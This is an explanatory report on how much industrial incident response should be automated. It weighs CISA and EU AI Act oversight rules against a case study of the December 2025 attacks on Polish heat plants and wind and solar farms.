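Zero trust is a security approach in which being inside a network gives nobody automatic access. Because an intruder may already be inside, the system keeps checking who is asking and whether the request makes sense. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with four other US departments and agencies, explains how far this approach suits a plant. It is mainly for federal organisations, though anyone can use it.

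Strict zero trust would cut off an operator whose login suddenly looked suspicious. The guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends short-lived, closely audited emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks. For similar reasons, it prefers digital signatures to full encryption for many control messages. If a certificate expires, a properly designed system can still read an unencrypted message, so the process doesn't have to stop.

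The guide supports EDR that looks for unusual behaviour, but warns companies to scope its blocking carefully, because blocking can interfere with operators' work or with processes that matter for safety. It says the response plan should define when and where to disconnect systems, and name people who are authorised in advance to do it. A person then still makes the decision, but doesn't have to wait for a manager's signature. The guide doesn't discuss authorising software in advance in the same way.

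Security staff should agree with operators on which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. If full isolation would disrupt the process, CISA suggests starting with "soft segmentation", a more limited separation at a chosen point in the network. The guide gives two examples of decisions a plan might include. If the company detects an intruder on the safety system's network, shutting down early may result in a financial loss instead of a possible accident. The plant may keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

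The first example fits the Triton attack, where a precautionary shutdown would have been sensible as soon as anyone understood what was happening. That doesn't mean software should trigger a shutdown, because ordinary detectors raise too many false alarms.

### The EU AI Act and software that can trip equipment

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. Those listed in Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These sectors cover the water works and the substation but not an ordinary factory, although another part of the Act covers AI in some machinery.

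These requirements apply only to AI systems. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a fixed rule that opens a breaker is outside its scope, regardless of what the breaker supplies.

For a learned system, the main question under the EU AI Act is whether it is a safety component. Article 3 defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows the term to systems that directly protect physical integrity, health or property. It says components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify, and gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of one that can.

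An intrusion-response tool that can trip equipment falls between these descriptions. The supplier can argue that the tool exists only to defeat intruders and that a trip is its strongest means of doing so. But stopping a turbine during an attack is usually meant to protect the turbine and the people near it, which is a physical purpose. The tool also fits the second half of the definition in Article 3 if a wrong trip could endanger someone. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the exclusion is a weak defence for such a tool.

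The table shows how these arguments might apply to AI at the water works.

| What the AI does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks alerts for an analyst | Not high-risk | Serves only cybersecurity |
| Blocks an intruder's address | Probably not high-risk | Serves only cybersecurity, though a wrong block could hide the tank's level |
| Replaces a suspect level reading | Unclear | Counters an attack and also keeps the tank within its limits |
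| Stops the pump to prevent an overflow | Probably high-risk | Directly protects people and property |

The Act classifies most systems by the use their supplier states, but a plant can change that use. If a plant buys a detector sold only for raising alerts and connects it to the pump's trip circuit, it may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then take on a manufacturer's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

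Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. Approval mode isn't compulsory, and a veto or automatic mode could comply if people can step in effectively, but a five-second countdown with nobody in the control room probably wouldn't.

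These duties are difficult to apply to a grid, where an operator can't undo a blackout as easily as a firewall rule. Pressing the stop button halts the AI, but may leave a breaker open and a hospital running on its generators. The supplier and the grid company would need to define a safe state for the equipment as well as the software.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Judging by the life-support experiment, awareness alone probably won't achieve much, so drills that include false advice would serve the article's purpose better.

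These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before the deadline are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a plant could run an older response tool for many years without having to meet these duties.

### European rules on incidents

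NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors. It applies through each member state's national law and covers most medium-sized and large companies in energy, water and parts of manufacturing. Companies must take proportionate measures, including incident handling and business continuity. Their management bodies must approve and oversee these measures and receive training, and they can be liable for failures.

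The NIS2 directive doesn't prescribe how far incident response should be automated, but management would find it hard to oversee the measures without knowing which actions software can take alone. NIS2 also defines an incident by its effect on data or services, whether or not there was an attacker. If response software wrongly blacks out a district, the company may therefore have to report the outage as a significant incident.

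The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity, Regulation 2024/1366, adds rules for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. National authorities identify these companies by their potential impact. The code requires them to manage cyber risks, monitor for attacks and share information about them, but it too lets each company decide how to respond. It is being phased in over several years.

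The reporting deadlines in these laws are more precise than anything they require about stopping an attack.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | The company determines that an incident is reportable | 1 hour |
| CIP-008 | The company determines that someone tried to compromise a covered system | End of the next day |
| EU electricity code | The company learns that an attack is reportable | 4 hours |
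| NIS2 | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |

All four reporting periods start only after someone has recognised the incident, so a slow check delays the deadline as well as the response. Reporting can then take up the time of the same few people who are needed for containment. A small plant would benefit from assigning the reporting to someone who is not needed in the control room.

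### Conflicts and gaps

CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving an AI system permanent access back in. This is a good defence against an intruder who takes over the AI, but an automated response has to send commands into the network. A tool that runs in a supplier's cloud can therefore either follow this advice or act quickly by itself. A plant that wants both needs to run the response software on site, where the plant has less computing power and has to maintain the software itself.

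The documents also classify software differently. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, a detector that lowers the tank's normal limit needs scrutiny because it can affect safety indirectly. The AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover the same detector if its supplier intends it only for cybersecurity. If handwritten rules replaced the learned model, the Act would not apply at all, though a wrong action would do just as much harm. A plant will therefore be safer if it bases its precautions on the physical effect of each action rather than on the legal category.

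Requirements in the United States also differ by sector. Electricity transmission companies must meet standards for monitoring and incident response. Larger water utilities must assess their risks and have an emergency plan, but no federal standard like CIP-015 requires them to monitor their control networks, even though small utilities are less likely to have their own analysts.

The largest gap is that none of these documents sets a numerical limit on how often an automated response may act on a false alert, or on how long a person may take to approve a response. They also don't require a test of whether the approver can recognise a wrong proposal. IEC 61511 requires a limit on false trips for safety functions, and a plant could extend that limit to its security software. If the owner accepts one false closure of a valve in ten years, closures that the security software orders by mistake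 should count towards that limit.

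## The attacks on Poland's energy sector in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, intruders attacked two combined heat and power plants, at least 30 wind and solar farms and a manufacturing company in Poland. Combined heat and power plants generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to buildings. Software blocked the attack at the larger plant, and operators recovered from the attack at the smaller one. Nobody was at the wind and solar farm substations that the intruders damaged.

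Most of the evidence comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, describes the larger plant and the wind and solar farms. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August, adds the smaller plant. *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026) reports that the EU and the UK blamed Russia's FSB intelligence agency for the December attack. However, CERT Polska has not said who attacked the smaller plant.

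Times in the table are local and mostly approximate.

| When | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | Large plant | An intruder explores the network and copies the company's account database |
| Early December | Large plant | An intruder tries to steal more passwords |
| 8 December | Wind and solar farms | Intruders change settings on some HMI computers |
| 18 to 25 December | Smaller plant | Intruders explore the network and connect to three PLCs |
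| 29 December, 5:30 | Smaller plant | Intruders become active again |
| 7:00 | Smaller plant | The attack on the control systems begins; the turbine stops |
| 7:30 | Smaller plant | Staff begin recovery |
| Morning | Large plant | Intruders launch a destructive program and EDR blocks it |
| Morning and afternoon | Wind and solar farms | Intruders disable RTUs; grid operators lose remote control |
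| 10:10 | Smaller plant | The intruders' last recorded activity in the plant's network |
| After 14:17 and after 15:10 | Large plant | Intruders try two modified versions of the program |

The next table covers only what the investigators reported.

| Site | What software did | What people did | What neither could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | EDR blocked the program while it was running | CERT Polska doesn't say | Recover overwritten data, except from backups |
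| Wind and solar farms | Local equipment kept generating | Worked out how to repair damaged RTUs | Control the farms remotely, or repair some devices on site |
| Smaller plant | No known response to the attack | Reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs | Recover the PLCs' logs |

### The automatic block at the large plant

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The intruders used a wiper there, a program that overwrites files so that nobody can recover them. They had taken over the accounts that manage the company's computers, so they could start the wiper on many machines at once. The antivirus software missed the wiper, which didn't belong to any known family of malware.

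The EDR software detected the wiper using decoy files. Ordinary programs have no reason to change these files, so the EDR blocks any program that does. The wiper overwrote almost everything it found and soon reached a decoy. Elastic Security Labs tested the same wiper against the decoys in its own EDR product, which also blocked it immediately and then raised an alert.

At the plant, the block halted the overwriting on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. The wiper presumably damaged any files it reached before a decoy, but CERT Polska doesn't report how many. ESET, which made the plant's EDR, says the block significantly limited the damage. ESET has an interest in saying so, but CERT Polska also reports that the block worked.

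Neither source discusses what would have happened in approval mode, but the EDR would presumably have sent an alert and left the wiper running until somebody answered. To work quickly, the wiper overwrote only small parts of large files. If it damaged 50 files a second (an invented figure), a ten-minute check would have let it damage 30,000 files on each machine, or 3 million on 100 machines. Even a 60-second veto countdown would have let it damage 3,000 files per machine. The original version also ended by shutting down or restarting the computer, so the machine might have stopped working before approval came.

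More than 100 machines would also have sent approval requests at about the same time. An analyst who spent one minute on each request would have needed over an hour and a half, assuming the wiper had not hit the analyst's own computer.

A mistaken block would have done little harm by comparison. If a backup tool had changed a decoy, the EDR would have stopped the tool and someone would have had to restart it. Under the approval rule, the case for acting at once is therefore strong. But that case is for blocking a program on an ordinary computer and doesn't extend to restarting a PLC. ESET found nothing in the wiper that targeted industrial equipment.

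The block stopped the wiper but did not remove the intruders. CERT Polska describes one more attempt that day with a modified version. ESET counts two more attempts, and found that its software appeared to have interfered with all three versions. The modified files have build times of 14:17 and 15:10 in Polish time. An attacker can forge such times, but CERT Polska found that they fit the likely order of events. The first attempt seems to have been in the morning, which would mean the intruders could still launch programs hours after the block.

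The attackers also tried to destroy data on server disks by booting a server into a different operating system. EDR installed on the server's normal system would probably not have been running then. CERT Polska doesn't say how much data they destroyed this way, or when and how staff locked them out.

### Months of earlier signs

People had far more time to respond before the wiper ran. CERT Polska traced suspicious activity at the large plant back to March–May 2025. The intruder used a central server to open files on other systems, most of which had "scada" in their names. The EDR detected a likely attempt to steal passwords, and in the second half of July the intruder copied the company's entire account database.

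Similar activity recurred late in the year. ESET dates one attempt to steal passwords to early December, about three weeks before the wiper attack. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruder was responsible for both periods.

The published accounts don't say how anyone responded to these signs. The EDR recorded some of them at the time, but CERT Polska doesn't say whether the EDR alerted an analyst, whether anyone read the alerts, or whether anyone had the authority to act on them. Investigators reconstructed other events later from the logs. Intruders copied the account database again in late 2025, perhaps because the company had changed its passwords after July, or perhaps because they were different intruders who had never had the first copy. It would therefore be wrong to use this plant as an example of alert fatigue.

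The signs were also harder to recognize than they look in a timeline. The intruders moved between computers using the same remote-access tool as the staff, and in the spring and summer they worked mostly during business hours. An analyst would have needed to ask whether a particular colleague had really logged in.

Approval mode would have suited this stage much better. The obvious response to a stolen account database is to reset every password in the company. If software did that by itself after a false alert, it could lock out operators and stop services that log in automatically. A person with days to decide could reset the passwords in stages and warn the control room first.

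### Wind and solar farms with unstaffed substations

Each wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. The intruders damaged the RTUs there, so grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms. The farms kept generating, because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose communication, as SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains.

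This was harmless that day, but would have been less so if the grid had needed the farms to reduce their output. In two cases, the intruders also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska doesn't say whether backup relays covered the same equipment. If they didn't, the equipment was running without short-circuit protection, and the control room might not have known because the RTU was also broken.

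Investigators disagree somewhat about how serious the attack could have become. According to CERT Polska, even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Dragos, which helped investigate, warned that suddenly losing this much generation could disturb the frequency enough to cause cascading failures, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*. Dragos also thought that local outages were more likely than a national one. CERT Polska's conclusion is probably the better guide to the risk because it is more specific to that day's conditions.

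The wiper used at the large plant also damaged data on HMI computers at some of the farms. CERT Polska doesn't mention EDR on those computers. The plant and these farms are the closest thing to a comparison between a site with an automatic block and sites with no reported block, although they differed in many other ways. Some HMIs were undamaged because they had different administrator passwords, which the intruders failed to guess.

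Defenders had time to detect the intruders here as well. The intruders had changed settings on HMI computers three weeks earlier, and on Christmas Day they scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm that used one manufacturer's RTUs. But according to Zero Day, Dragos found that they compromised many sites "without triggering detection". The logs were so poor that investigators couldn't tell whether the intruders had also tried to send operating commands.

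An automatic response could have cut each substation's outside connection. The grid operator would still have immediately lost view and control of the farm, as it did in the attack, but the RTUs would have survived, and reconnecting a link is much easier than repairing a controller. Dragos told SecurityWeek that responders had developed a way to repair RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. If a team needed one day per site, three teams would need ten days to visit 30 farms.

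The intruders controlled the substation's firewall, so the cut would have had to come from another device or from the grid operator's end. Owners may be reluctant to pay for this at every small site. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* notes that such sites have tight budgets and that many are too small for the rules written for larger facilities. The sites also often share the same configuration, so an attack that works at one can work at many, and a tested response could likewise be copied from site to site.

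CISA advises companies to plan for inoperative OT devices in their response plans, in an alert reprinted by Manufacturing Business Technology. For a wind farm, this means keeping spare RTUs and having people who can reach the site and operate it by hand.

### The stopped turbine at the smaller plant

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 residents. Intruders entered it from one of the compromised wind farms, over a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. Their gateway was a small controller that connected the plant to this network.

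At about 7:00 on 29 December, the intruders attacked the control systems. Plant staff later told CERT Polska that the intruders had put the PLCs into stop mode and set a password so that nobody could restart or reprogram them. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. The intruders also reset ten network devices and gave them unusable addresses to slow the recovery.

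Staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the PLCs to factory settings, which bypassed the password, and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response. The heat stored in the pipes and buildings probably gave them some extra time too, though CERT Polska doesn't mention it.

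The operators did all this without knowing that they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. That was a reasonable guess, because contractors' mistakes presumably stop far more turbines than attacks do. An unknown password and changed settings on ten devices are harder to explain as a mistake, but CERT Polska doesn't say when the staff discovered them.

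The wrong diagnosis doesn't seem to have slowed the recovery, and may even have sped it up, since nobody waited for a security investigation. But it left the intruders in the network until about 10:10, some two hours and 40 minutes after recovery began. The published evidence suggests they could have tried to stop the PLCs again during that time. CERT Polska doesn't report another attempt or explain why there wasn't one. In the laboratory exercise of Powell and colleagues, the team restarted the line while it was disconnected from the business network, a precaution that operators have no reason to take if they blame a contractor.

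The factory reset also erased the PLCs' logs, and Siemens, their manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them. The intruders damaged the gateway controller so badly that it could not start, and they erased the logs on the wind farm's firewall. Investigators found the intruders' route partly because a router at the wind farm ran older software that kept its event records after a reset. The analysis took more than three months.

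With a turbine down in freezing weather, restoring it first was probably the right choice. A plant can avoid this choice by continuously copying its logs and network traffic to a separate machine, if the copying doesn't overload old equipment.

The plant reported the outage "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, much as SektorCERT could connect events at several Danish companies. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts this voluntary report with the narrower reporting duties under NIS2. If the staff had reported only confirmed attacks, investigators might never have found the cause.

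### What automatic action could have done at the smaller plant

The intruders were active in the plant's network for an hour and a half before they attacked the control systems, and had first explored it 11 days earlier. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* lists signs that a network monitor could have flagged, including scans and connections to PLCs from unexpected computers. Netresec sells training in this kind of monitoring, but its examples match what CERT Polska later found in the records. Netresec also infers from the shortage of logs that the plant had too little monitoring, which seems likely.

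If there had been an alert, software could have cut the connection between the gateway and the rest of the plant. The gateway carried data to the grid operator, so a false alert would probably have interrupted that data for a while without affecting the plant's own control room. That makes automatic mode reasonable. Here too, cutting the connection would have required a separate firewall.

But approval mode could have worked here too, because the plant needed an alert more than a fast response. If an alert had come at 5:30, even the 45-minute approval in Booz Allen's simulation would have been finished before 7:00.

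Speed would have mattered more after 7:00. A PLC stops as soon as it accepts a stop command, and a monitor that only observes traffic can't reverse it. The intruders went from one PLC to the next, so an automatic block after the first stop might have kept the others running. CERT Polska doesn't give the intervals between the stops, so it isn't clear how fast the block would have had to be.

The maintenance work could have made some of these rules ineffective. Netresec suggests an alert for any stop command outside a scheduled maintenance window, but maintenance was in progress that morning. NERC's drafting team also accepts that plants may suppress alerts during such work. A rule based on the sender would have been more useful, because the gateway presumably never had a legitimate reason to stop a PLC, even during maintenance.

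Automatically restarting the turbine would have been a mistake, because a contractor might have stopped it on purpose and been working on it. Someone had to check for this before starting it again. The password would have prevented an automatic restart anyway.

CERT Polska recommends the simpler measure of allowing only necessary connections between such a gateway and the plant's control network. This rule would probably have prevented the intruders from reaching the PLCs through the gateway, even if nobody had detected them.
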